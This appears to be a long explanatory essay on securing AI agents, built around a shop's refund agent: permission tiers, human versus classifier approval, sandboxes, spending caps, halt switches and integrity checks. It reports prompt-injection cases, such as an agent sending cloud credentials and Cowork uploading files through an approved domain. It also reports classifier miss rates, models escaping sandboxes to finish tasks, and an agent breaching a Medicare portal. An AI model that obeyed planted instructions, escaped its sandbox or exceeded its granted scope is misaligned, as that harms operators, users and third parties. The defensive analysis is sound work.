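All the test tasks were legitimate, so the results don't cover task descriptions written by an attacker. Noyan expects the model to grant too many permissions in that case. Since customers write the refund requests, the shop should base permissions on its own record of the task, such as "refund request, order 1042", not on the customer's email.

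### Deciding alone and having access

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, grades agents by how far their design lets them work without the user. Its five levels are named after the user's role. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over at any time. A consultant gives advice while the agent leads. An approver steps in only when the agent is stuck or is about to do something consequential. An observer can only watch or switch the agent off.

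The essay separates an agent's autonomy from the set of tools it can use. An agent that runs calculations in the background all day with only a calculator has high autonomy but can affect very little. Another agent might have dozens of tools but ask its user before using any of them.

Access limits the harm an agent can do, while autonomy affects how much it does before anyone can intervene. If the refund agent works alone overnight with a total budget of $50, the shop can lose at most $50 in refunds by morning. If it has unlimited payment access but a clerk must confirm each refund, one careless confirmation could cost the shop $20,000. A platform that always raises access and autonomy together can't offer the combination of high autonomy and low access that protects the shop in the first case.

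The essay proposes that outside bodies issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. A developer would have to renew the certificate after giving the agent a new tool, because the tool might change how the agent interacts with its user.

### Four tiers for the refund agent

The shop could combine these ideas as follows. Each tier includes the permissions of the one before, except where the table changes the conditions.

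| Tier | What the agent may do | Conditions | What staff do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Draft | Read a request and its matching order, then draft a reply and a recommendation | The lookup hides home addresses and card numbers | Send all replies and issue all refunds |
| 2. Reply | Send replies to customers | Approved templates only, sent to the address on the order | Issue all refunds and check a sample of replies |
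| 3. Propose | Submit refunds for payment | One refund per order, to the original card | Approve each refund |
| 4. Refund | Issue refunds alone | Up to $50 each and $1,000 a day | Approve larger refunds and check a sample of the rest |

The agent may not change customers' details, its own limits or a payment's destination at any tier. The payment system should enforce the caps, since the agent might fail to follow an instruction in its prompt. The templates at tier 2 prevent the agent from promising refunds it isn't allowed to issue.

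Only tier 4 produces the $2 saving. The lower tiers may still save staff some typing, and they give the shop a record it can use to decide whether to promote the agent.

### Permissions that are too coarse

A tier can be no more precise than the permissions in it. In Noyan's experiment, permission to read the database accounted for 34% of the risk-weighted excess that the model still granted. This permission covered both harmless and sensitive records, so granting it would expose too much even if the model perfectly predicted which tasks needed the database.

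Noyan also tried replacing the model's decisions about external email with a fixed list of what to allow. This reduced the share of tasks missing a permission from 21% to 18% and made the grants more precise. Noyan concludes that more detailed permissions would now help more than a better model. Java's history is a reason not to make permissions too detailed. A sensible compromise is to split a permission only when it covers actions with very different risks, such as refunding a kettle and refunding a $20,000 catering order.

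### Harmless permissions that combine

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) points out that reviewing permissions one at a time can miss dangerous combinations. Suppose the refund agent could update a customer's email address and send an order history to the address on file. Each permission is reasonable for customer service, but anyone who persuaded the agent to use both could obtain a stranger's order history. An agent that cannot read sensitive data may also be able to approve another agent's access to it. Java had a similar problem. OpenJDK notes that some permissions let a program perform a series of safe operations whose combined effect should have required a more powerful permission.

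Noyan tested rules that forbid dangerous combinations of permissions, such as removing web access from most tasks that could read the database. The rules made no difference while the prediction model was working, because the model never granted a forbidden pair. Without the model, they reduced the weighted permissions of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but also blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 didn't need both permissions in the pair. Noyan suggests waiting until a task has used one permission and then blocking the other, but has not tested this.

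### Reading that turns into acting

Jiang and colleagues' "instruction access" tier depends on an agent being able to read a skill's instructions without acting on them. Prompt injection makes this unreliable, because the same model reads the text and chooses which tools to use. Jiang and colleagues warn that this tier effectively becomes supervised execution unless the platform separates reading from acting. The refund agent's draft tier avoids the problem because the agent has no tool for sending messages or money, whatever instructions a customer's email contains.

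At higher tiers, the agent has such tools. *SUDOBENCH* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ten models could tell which requests they should carry out, using 135 pairs of scenarios in which the request stayed the same but its authorisation changed. In one pair, a memo asked the agent to email out a client's contact list. One version was written by a verified colleague and the other by an unverified outsider.

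The four agent systems that Siu and colleagues examined normally give models no information about authorisation. Under this condition, the models carried out both requests in 55% of pairs. When the models received a label showing the source of each text and a list of permitted actions, they handled both requests correctly in 49% of pairs. The models date from spring 2026, so newer ones may do better.

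Siu and colleagues conclude that the software around the model should check authorisation. They calculate that blocking every unauthorised action would raise the success rate to only 63%, because the models failed to carry out 37% of authorised requests. For the refund shop, the check would still prevent unauthorised refunds, which are the more expensive mistake, since staff can handle valid refunds that the agent wrongly refuses.

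## Who approves an agent's actions

The shop can let its refund agent look up any order and forbid it to change its own limits. A blanket rule doesn't work for $400 refunds, which are right for some customers and wrong for others, so each case has to be judged. A person can approve every such action, or approve a plan that covers many of them. The platform can instead use a classifier, a second model that reads each proposed action and allows or blocks it.

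Platforms mix these methods. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, OpenAI's Operator agent asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can also hand an action back for a person to edit, so a clerk could change a $400 refund to $40. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, offers all three ways of approving actions, and Anthropic has published figures on how people use them.

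### Approving each action

In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent stops before most commands and file edits, and the user allows or refuses each one. The user is well placed to judge because they know best what they wanted. But after enough harmless prompts, people stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue.

Users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these prompts are probably for safe commands, which a careful reviewer would approve too, so the approval rate alone doesn't show how carefully users review them. It is more telling that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the checks.

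*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about how they handle agents' permission requests. Fewer than half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of a faster tool.

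Even an attentive user may not learn much from an approval prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a Python setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

Better approval prompts seem to help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Planted text leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine unless the reviewer knows where the report's contents came from.

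Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. With an ordinary prompt, the volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe requests. They approved 24% with a screen that repeated the user's restriction and described the combined effect of the earlier steps, and 32.5% with a plain log of the same facts. Most of the benefit therefore came from having the information, and the difference between the screen and the log could be chance.

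The fuller screen raised the typical decision time from 16 seconds to 33, and volunteers approved slightly fewer legitimate requests. Platform designers who want people to spend half a minute on each decision can't ask them to make hundreds a day.

### Approving a plan

An agent can ask for approval less often by asking about the whole job at once. In Claude Code's Plan Mode, the agent explores the project and proposes a plan, which the user can edit, approve or send back. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) explains that this moves oversight from single steps to overall strategy, where users tend to want to exercise judgment.

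Users reject 39% of plans and 3% of permission prompts. This difference overstates the value of plans as a safety measure, because rejecting a plan in Claude Code means asking the agent to keep planning, and many of those users probably wanted a better design rather than saw a danger. Still, users must be reading at least some of the plans to reject so many.

For the shop, a plan might read: "Refund everyone who bought a kettle from the March batch, at the price they paid, once the serial number matches." It might cover 60 refunds, and a manager can judge it in a minute. But the manager can't tell from the plan that one customer has sent a forged photograph, or that the agent will misread a serial number. The plan also doesn't stop the agent from departing from it.

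Someone or something still has to check the work after a plan is approved. The coding agent Devin has a second checkpoint when the code is ready for review, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 48 participants tried confirming an agent's work at intermediate points instead of only at the end. They finished 13.5% faster, and 81% preferred this approach. When a user approves a plan in Claude Code, the usual choice is to carry it out in auto mode, where a classifier reviews the individual steps.

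### Letting a classifier decide

Auto mode became the default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026. Anthropic's current documentation describes how it routes each action, with some exceptions:

1. If the action matches a rule the user has written, such as "always allow this test command", the rule settles it.
2. If the action only reads information, or edits a file inside the project folder, it goes ahead.
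3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands and web requests.

File edits can skip the classifier because the user can review them later through version control. Auto mode suspends very broad rules, such as one allowing any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast first check gives a yes-or-no answer and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model checks it again, reasoning before it decides. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and can look for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

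The second stage makes the system much less annoying but somewhat less safe. Anthropic's engineering report on auto mode describes a test on 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees. The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of them, while the full system blocked 0.4%, or about 40. On 52 real overeager actions, the first stage alone would have let 6.6% through, while the full system let through 17%, or about nine. With only 52 cases, the true rate for the full system could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

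Those figures are for an earlier classifier. Anthropic has since changed the default model and given the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, attacked the system with synthetic cases, and these changes then cut the miss rate on such attacks from 12% to 7%.

A classifier that reads commands can miss the same harms as a person who reads them, because the same command can have different effects in different projects. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard clean-up command that deletes temporary files in one project but source code in another, because each project has its own definition of "clean". In the paper's tests, coding tasks ended in harm 14.8% of the time with auto mode and 19.7% with no approval at all. Both the agent and the classifier ran on models from companies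 other than Anthropic, so these are not the error rates of the product Anthropic ships.

Wu and colleagues then replaced the classifier with a system that first runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and shows the approver what changed. With the same models, harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. On a second set of tasks, where harmless-looking tools hid the damage, it fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. This is strong evidence that the approver had lacked information.

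### People against the classifier

Anthropic compared its classifier with human reviewers before making auto mode the default. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

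The testers blocked the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, but the classifier's rate stayed flat. The testers caught six commands that the classifier allowed, so using both reviewers would have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943.

There are some reasons to doubt the size of the gap. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose from a careless click. A developer might check a command more carefully if it could delete a month of their work. Anthropic also ran the study itself, on a product it sells, when deciding whether to make auto mode the default. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

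Data from real projects show a similar pattern. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

People did much better in an independent study. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Those who decided whether to allow each action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the assigned task.

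Seven of the 18 actions in Yan's study were out of bounds, so participants often saw that the agent could overstep. Anthropic's testers saw one bad command among many harmless ones. The people and tasks also differed, but the rarity of bad commands probably explains much of the gap. Any agent good enough to use should rarely make bad requests, so the lower figure is safer to plan around, at least for long sessions.

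Yan also tested a combination in which a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to a person. The model referred all seven out-of-bounds actions, but people approved 46% of them. A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. They blocked only about 40% of the out-of-bounds actions.

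### Why consent is harder to judge than danger

Some of those approvals may have been sensible, depending on what the user wanted. For example, most of Yan's participants let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had asked it to do this, but many travellers would welcome it.

Anthropic's test avoided this difficulty by using clearly dangerous commands. Many real decisions are less clear. Overwriting a software project's shared history is dangerous, but correct if the user asked for it. A reviewer can see most of the danger from the command and its target, but judging consent requires working out what the user meant, and the user may never have thought about the question.

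Anthropic's classifier tends to fail when judging whether a user has approved an action. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but accepted weak evidence of permission. For example, it took a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the commit history. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every version it tried did more harm than good.

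Other agents have the same problem. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested the automatic checkers in three widely used coding agents and found that the checkers wrongly approved between 54% and 93% of actions outside the scope of the user's request. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, neither the request nor any tool output specifically prohibited the action, so the checkers often had to infer the limit.

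Writing the limit down helps the agent as well as the checker. When the researchers added explicit rules and ran the tasks again 384 times, the agents proposed no out-of-scope actions. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) removed only the statement of what the user had consented to from the prompt, and Claude Code's rate of overeager behaviour rose from 0% to 17.1%. However, users rarely list what is off-limits, so a platform can't count on them to do it.

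Claude Code requires specific consent. According to its documentation, "you can force-push" doesn't clear a block on overwriting history, because the user must also name the branch. An approval normally covers one action. A prohibition such as "don't push" lasts until the user lifts it, but the classifier has to find it in the conversation each time, and Claude Code may drop the prohibition when it condenses a long session. A rule is the better choice for a user who needs a guarantee.

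A shop manager who tells the refund agent to "sort out Mrs Henderson's complaint" may mean a $400 refund or a polite apology, so the agent can't tell what the manager has approved. A written policy, such as refunds up to $50 for damage reported within 30 days, sets out in advance what the agent may do for most customers, and the agent can ask about the rest.

### How habits change with experience

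People change how they supervise an agent as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February 2026, found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common. Users with around 10 sessions stopped the agent in 5% of its turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

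Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent, with experienced users approving fewer actions beforehand but stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, since a new user who checks every step has little reason to interrupt, and an experienced one may have learned to spot trouble. But experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Manual approval was the default at the time, so some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people finding the setting.

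Users' reasons for interrupting an agent also make interruption a doubtful substitute for approval. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Such interruptions help the project, but they don't show that users would catch a dangerous command in time. Users also interrupt only after the agent has started work. They can still fix a badly written function at that point, but they can't stop an email that has already gone out.

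### Where human review still pays

Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that serve real customers. An engineer about to change a live database can read one command with full attention, and knows whether anyone agreed to the change. By contrast, the people who missed 86% of dangerous commands in one study were clicking through routine prompts.

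Having a person review every refund can leave the shop worse off than having no review. Suppose the refund agent gets 98% of refunds right and, with no review, loses the shop $2,040 per thousand refunds. If a clerk approves each refund but catches only 13.6% of the wrong ones, the same rate as Anthropic's testers, about 17 wrong refunds per thousand still get through and cost roughly $3,460. The shop no longer saves $2 on each correct refund to offset that cost, because a person has handled them all. To improve on having no review, the clerk would have to catch at least 49% of the wrong refunds.

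A classifier with the error rates in Anthropic's engineering report would turn the loss into a gain of about $1,270, if staff handled whatever it blocked. The shop shouldn't expect to match those rates without testing, because a wrong refund can look exactly like a right one, while a command to delete a database is easier to recognize as dangerous. The shop could let the classifier check refunds of $50 or less and send larger ones to the clerk, with the order, the customer's photograph and any earlier claims on the same screen.

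## Sandboxes and limits on damage

A clerk and a classifier can both miss the same bad refund. Better review makes such misses rarer but doesn't limit what they cost. The shop also needs limits that still apply when every check has failed, such as a sandbox around the agent's program and a cap on what the agent can spend.

### Why a sandbox doesn't depend on the agent's motives

A sandbox limits the loss in the same way whether the agent made a mistake, followed a planted instruction or was dishonest from the start. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, gives the example of credentials, such as passwords and access keys. If they never enter the sandbox, no user, model or outside attacker can steal them from it. The same sandbox would cap the shop's loss at the same amount for Agents A and B, which failed equally often but for opposite reasons.

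In a security exercise on Anthropic's own staff, a researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup work but included a request to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Many checks on a model compare its actions with what the user asked for, and this action can pass them because the request was in the user's own prompt. Anthropic concluded that only limits on outgoing connections and on which files the agent could read would have stopped the theft.

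Relying on a sandbox still means trusting that the agent can't get out. Anthropic has seen Claude models "helpfully" escape a sandbox to finish a task, and it notes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions. A platform that relies on a sandbox can ignore the agent's intentions, but it should retest the sandbox whenever it moves to a more capable model.

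### Limits inside the program

Jansen and Karygiannis base their account of isolation on the reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to reach something outside its own area. No program should be able to bypass the monitor or tamper with it, and it should be small enough for people to analyse and test. Isolation methods differ mainly in where this check happens.

In software fault isolation, a method from the 1990s, the platform rewrites untrusted code before running it so that every memory access stays inside a region set aside for that code. A faulty module then can't overwrite other modules' memory. The method is fast when modules communicate often, and trusted code runs at full speed. But confining memory doesn't stop a program from deleting files through the operating system, so the platform has to control requests to the operating system separately.

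The other method is safe interpretation. An interpreter reads a program's commands and carries them out, so it can refuse the harmful ones or replace them with safer versions. Jansen and Karygiannis suggest refusing the command that runs arbitrary text as a program. The main drawback is the skill needed to write rules that are neither too strict nor too loose. Java's version also couldn't track how much memory, processor time and network capacity each part of a program used, so an agent stuck in a loop could still stall the machine.

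The refund agent's tools work much like a safe interpreter, because the agent can only issue commands that the shop has defined. Coding agents can't work this way because most of their job is running newly written code, so their limits have to come from the computer that runs it.

### Operating-system limits

An operating system can restrict any program it runs, whatever language the program is in. Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can both use these restrictions on people's own computers. By default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands from Codex can write only to the current project folder and temporary folders, and have no network access. Claude Code's sandbox is similar, and the same limits apply to any process that a command starts.

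These limits add little delay and spare users many approval prompts. Anthropic found that its sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. Wiesen, an OpenAI engineer, recalls that before Codex had a sandbox for Windows, users there had to approve nearly every command or let the agent run everything unrestricted. But sandboxes take work to maintain. Anthropic's report on auto mode calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because someone has to configure each new capability.

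An administrator who knows only that an agent has a sandbox doesn't know much about what the agent can reach. According to Anthropic's documentation, for example, Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands. The agent's own file and web tools follow permission rules instead, and local connectors to other software run with the user's full access. If the sandbox can't start, perhaps because a component is missing, Claude Code by default runs the commands without it. Claude Code may also rerun a command outside the sandbox if it fails inside, though in most modes a person or a classifier must approve this first.

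### Containers and virtual machines

A container gives a program its own files and processes, though it usually shares the kernel, the core of the host's operating system. Anthropic's chat product, claude.ai, runs code in containers on Anthropic's servers and discards the files after each session. The code can't access the user's computer, but the agent is less useful because it can't open the user's files or keep a workspace between sessions.

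A container does not protect its contents from code running inside it. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs with full access in a development container, a malicious project can send out anything it finds there, including Codex's own credentials.

A virtual machine goes further by imitating a whole computer with its own kernel. A program that takes over this inner system still has to break through the software separating it from the real machine. Anthropic chose a virtual machine for Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, because it couldn't expect typical users to judge whether a shell command was safe. On the user's computer, the code the agent runs can reach only the folders the user shares.

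Starting a virtual machine takes longer, and in Cowork's first version a failed start made the whole product unusable. Anthropic later moved the agent's main loop outside the virtual machine, so that only the code the agent runs stays inside. Isolation also blocks the security software that companies use to monitor their computers, so administrators have to collect logs afterwards instead of watching them live. The agent can still ruin files in the shared folder unless the user shares it as read-only. Users can also let the agent edit files but not delete them.

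### Network limits and credentials

Network limits control what leaves the machine, usually by blocking every destination except those on a list. In the cloud version of Codex, a setup phase can go online to install software, and the agent then works offline by default. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a looser policy for the company's own staff, which allows expected destinations, blocks a few known bad ones, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Approval requests sometimes interrupt employees, and the agent can still misuse any allowed destination.

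Both companies also try to keep credentials away from the agent. Codex's cloud version removes them before the agent starts work. Cowork leaves the user's credentials on the real machine and gives the virtual machine a limited token for each session, which Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's own login.

This stops a hijacked agent from carrying off a password that someone could use next week, but it doesn't stop misuse during the session.

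### How much the refund agent can lose

None of these layers can tell a wrong refund from a right one, so the shop also needs limits on amounts. Suppose the agent can issue 30 refunds an hour, and staff need four hours to notice that something is wrong. The most the shop can lose is:

*maximum loss = largest refund × refunds per hour × hours to detection*

At $200 a refund, this comes to 200 × 30 × 4, or $24,000. The formula has no error rate because we treat every refund as wrong. It requires the maximum size of a refund, but $200 has so far been an average. Unless the payment system enforces $200 as a limit, one $20,000 catering refund would nearly double the loss.

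A rate limit reduces the second factor. Limiting the agent to 15 refunds an hour would halve the maximum loss, but would also slow legitimate work on a busy day. *AGENTCAP* points out that such limits can't distinguish a legitimate call from an attacker-directed call that stays within the limit.

A daily cap of $1,000 helps much more. At $200 each, the agent reaches the cap after five refunds, or ten minutes, and the shop loses at most $1,000 a day however long staff take to notice. (If the cap resets at midnight, a bad four hours that straddle it could cost $2,000. A cap on any 24-hour period avoids this.)

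The cap also has a cost. Suppose customers make 100 valid claims a day, averaging $40. A $1,000 cap lets the agent handle about 25 of them, and the other 75 go to staff, which costs the shop $150 a day in lost savings. A $5,000 cap would cover all $4,000 of valid claims and still cut the worst case from $24,000 to $5,000. The $1,000 cap saves another $4,000 if the agent malfunctions for a day, so it is worth the $150 a day only if that happens more than about once a month. That might be a reasonable fear for a new agent with no record, but probably not for one that has worked well for a year.

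Caps are weaker against slow losses. If agent B's accomplices collect $900 a day for 30 days, they take $27,000 without reaching the $1,000 daily cap. That is more than the agent could lose in four hours with no cap, so the shop still has to look for fraud.

### Undoing and stopping

The shop can also hold each approved refund for a day before sending the money, so that staff who notice a problem within four hours can cancel all the bad ones. Customers wait a day longer, which most would tolerate.

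Coding agents get a similar benefit from version control, which records every earlier state of a project. OpenAI advises users to save their work there frequently so they can undo changes in small steps. By default, Codex's sandbox makes the folder holding this history read-only, so that a command can't destroy the history along with the code. No similar method can undo a disclosure, so if an agent emails a customer's order history to a stranger, the shop can't get it back.

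Stopping an agent also takes time. In *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, Stan (2026) reported that the agent had reached the internet from one of OpenAI's training sandboxes. Without a daily cap, the refund agent could issue 75 refunds in two and a half hours, worth up to $15,000.

OpenAI has since built a central halt switch for its research systems. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the switch stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also if the control system itself goes down. The shop could copy the second feature by having the payment system refuse refunds whenever the monitor is offline, but customers would then have to go to staff for refunds.

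The 35 seconds begin only when someone decides to act. At one refund every two minutes, the refund agent can make at most one more payment in that time, so nearly all the loss occurs before the decision. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects something concerning. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they should pause the work. If each step took the full half hour, the refund agent could lose $6,000. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models.

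Software can make some of these decisions without waiting for a person. In auto mode, Claude Code normally asks the user what to do after repeated blocks, but if it is running unattended, the session ends instead. By default, *AGENTCAP* removes an agent's permission to change anything after two anomalies and isolates the agent after the third. Neither safeguard would stop agent B, because its false refunds look normal.

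### Harm through permitted channels

An agent that cannot affect anything outside its sandbox would be safe but useless. The refund agent has to send emails and request payments, and it can do harm through either. Limiting what an agent can do through such channels is therefore often more useful than adding another layer of isolation.

Anthropic learned this from an outside security report about Cowork. The virtual machine blocked most of the internet but allowed connections to Anthropic's own service, which Cowork needs. A malicious file in a user's folder led Claude to upload other files through that service to an attacker's account. The network filter let the data through because the destination was on the approved list.

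Anthropic fixed the problem by accepting only requests that carry the session's own token. It now treats each approved destination as permission to use everything available there. It also observed that the filter it had written itself failed, while the standard isolation software did not.

In a more serious case in June 2026, OpenAI researchers had an agent use the internet to research public spending on medicines. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent tried different ways to get the information and gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It reached both public and non-public files. By late September, the government had found no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information, though investigations were continuing. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare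 "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other government systems may have been compromised.

A list of approved websites might not have prevented this, because a portal of Medicare statistics is the kind of site someone would approve for research on medicine spending. The operator would have needed to restrict what the agent could do on the site, for example by letting it only read published pages.

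The harm also fell on a third party. If an agent has open access to the internet, a spending cap and a sandbox designed to protect the operator's files and money do nothing to protect other people's computers.

Detection was slow too. OpenAI learned of the breach in August, while reviewing misaligned behaviour by its models, and told the Australian government on 10 September in an email to a general mailbox. If the refund agent went wrong and nobody noticed for two months, a $1,000 daily cap would still allow a loss of about $60,000.

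OpenAI tightened security on its research systems in August, though it attributed the changes to a separate incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and to the hacking ability of its forthcoming Astra model. It now requires stronger isolation for programs that models write. It also designed its network controls so that breaking into one component isn't enough to reach the internet. The work was expensive, and OpenAI paused some training for two weeks while doing it.

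OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, describes how the company moved training offline and had its strongest models attack the boundaries, where they found weaknesses even in hardened virtual machines. These weaknesses are a reason to combine isolation with monitoring, however strong the isolation seems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats sandboxed research environments as one of several layers of defence, alongside alignment testing and monitoring models in use.

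OpenAI can train a model offline because practice tasks don't need live websites. The refund agent has to deal with real customers, so the shop can only restrict its channels. Its permission tiers already limit refunds to the original card and emails to the address on the order, so an outsider can't redirect either. An accomplice who has bought a kettle can still claim a false refund on it, and the payment will go through as long as the agent is under its cap.

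## Integrity of the agent and of what it reads

Sandboxes and caps limit the damage after an agent goes wrong. Integrity checks address two possible causes earlier, by looking for changes to the agent's program and stored state and by tracking where the text it reads came from.

### What a signature proves

An author signs a program by combining its code with a secret key to produce a short string, the signature. Anyone with the author's public key can check the signature against the code, and the check fails if even one character has changed. Farmer and colleagues count this among the easy parts of agent security.

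As with Java applets, a valid signature shows only the code's origin and integrity, so the fraudulent agent B could carry one. Wilhelm, Staamann and Buttyán point out in *On the Problem of Trust in Mobile Agent Systems* that when the signer is an unknown company, the user gains only accountability. The shop would know whom to pursue if the agent did damage, unless the company had covered its tracks.

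A language-model agent also has parts that its operator may be unable to check. The shop can verify the written instructions and the software around the model. But if it rents the model over the internet, it has to take the provider's word that today's model is the one it tested last month.

### Checking an agent's state

A signature only works for the parts of an agent that stay the same. The flight-booking agent described earlier collects fares as it travels, so its stored state has to change. Its sender can still sign the number of seats, which would have stopped the first airline from changing two seats to 100. The sender can't sign the fares because the agent hasn't collected them yet.

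Corrupted state can turn a harmless agent into a malicious one. Farmer and colleagues describe an agent that visits a suspect computer, lists the programs running there and takes the list back to a trusted computer. The agent stores both computers' addresses. An attacker who controls the suspect computer can swap the addresses and send the agent back to the start of its program. The agent then lists the trusted computer's programs and delivers the list to the attacker, even though its code still matches its signature.

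In 1996, Farmer and colleagues proposed a defence called state appraisal. The agent's maker writes a function that checks the agent's stored state for signs of corruption, and signs it together with the code so that nobody can change it without detection. Each platform runs the function before starting the agent and sets the agent's permissions according to the result. An agent in a good state can also receive different permissions on different platforms. For example, the data-collecting agent needs only ordinary permissions on a suspect computer, but must be able to write to a protected database when it returns home.

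The refund agent doesn't travel, but it keeps notes between sessions. Before each session, the platform could check that the notes list no order twice and that every approval they mention also appears in the payment system. If a check failed, the agent would stay at the draft tier until someone had looked at the notes.

State appraisal catches only corruption that the function's author anticipated. A booking for 100 seats on behalf of one customer is easy to flag, but a rival's fare that someone has raised from $200 to $240 looks like any other fare. For this case, Farmer and colleagues suggest encrypting each fare so that only the sender's computer can read it. The agent then has to choose the flight on a neutral machine instead of an airline's.

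### Hostile platforms

State appraisal protects a platform from the agents it receives. An agent's owner also needs protection from the platform, which can read and change everything the agent carries. Farmer and colleagues see no reliable way to tell whether someone has altered a remote platform. An inspection program running there could itself be fake, and test agents would catch only careless cheats, since a clever one would cheat rarely and only when it mattered. The owner can't check the agent's answer either, because an owner who sends an agent to find the cheapest flight, for example, doesn't already know which flight that is.

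Wilhelm and colleagues define trust in a party as the belief that it will follow its published policy. They find four grounds for this belief: the party's own word, its reputation, its fear of punishment, and a mechanism that makes violations impossible. Reputation and punishment depend on somebody discovering the violation, and a platform that copies a card number may leave no trace. They therefore favour making violations impossible, which they say requires tamper-proof hardware.

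In this design, each platform contains a sealed computer that generates its own secret key, which even the platform's owner can't read. The agent's owner checks a certificate from the sealed computer's manufacturer, then encrypts the agent with the matching public key. The platform can load the encrypted agent into the sealed computer but can't decrypt it itself.

The paper uses a shopping agent to show that encryption alone isn't enough. The agent carries the details of several credit cards and should reveal only the one it pays with. A dishonest platform could copy the encrypted agent, let the original pay with the first card, then load the copy and claim to accept only the second. To prevent this, the sealed computer has a clock and a small permanent memory. The agent records its identity in that memory and won't run a second time. It also expires after a few days, so the sealed computer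 can eventually delete the record.

The agent's owner now has to trust the manufacturer. Wilhelm and colleagues accept that, in theory, they have only replaced one trusted party with another. In practice, they expected hundreds of manufacturers and millions of platforms, so experts could inspect the manufacturers far more easily. A manufacturer also has no connection to the machines it has sold, so it gains nothing directly from a faulty one. This is a good argument for protecting card numbers, but a sealed computer doesn't help with a badly made agent, because it will run the agent's mistakes as written.

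### Biba's rules and the low-water mark

An intact agent on an honest platform can still do harm because of something it reads. In 1977, Kenneth Biba of the MITRE Corporation published a set of rules for this problem, long before language models existed. Each program and each piece of data has an integrity level, and two rules govern what a program may do:

- **No reading from below:** a program may read only data at its own level or higher.
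- **No writing above:** a program may change only data at its own level or lower.

Together, the rules ensure that however many programs pass a piece of text along, the last copy can't have a higher level than the original.

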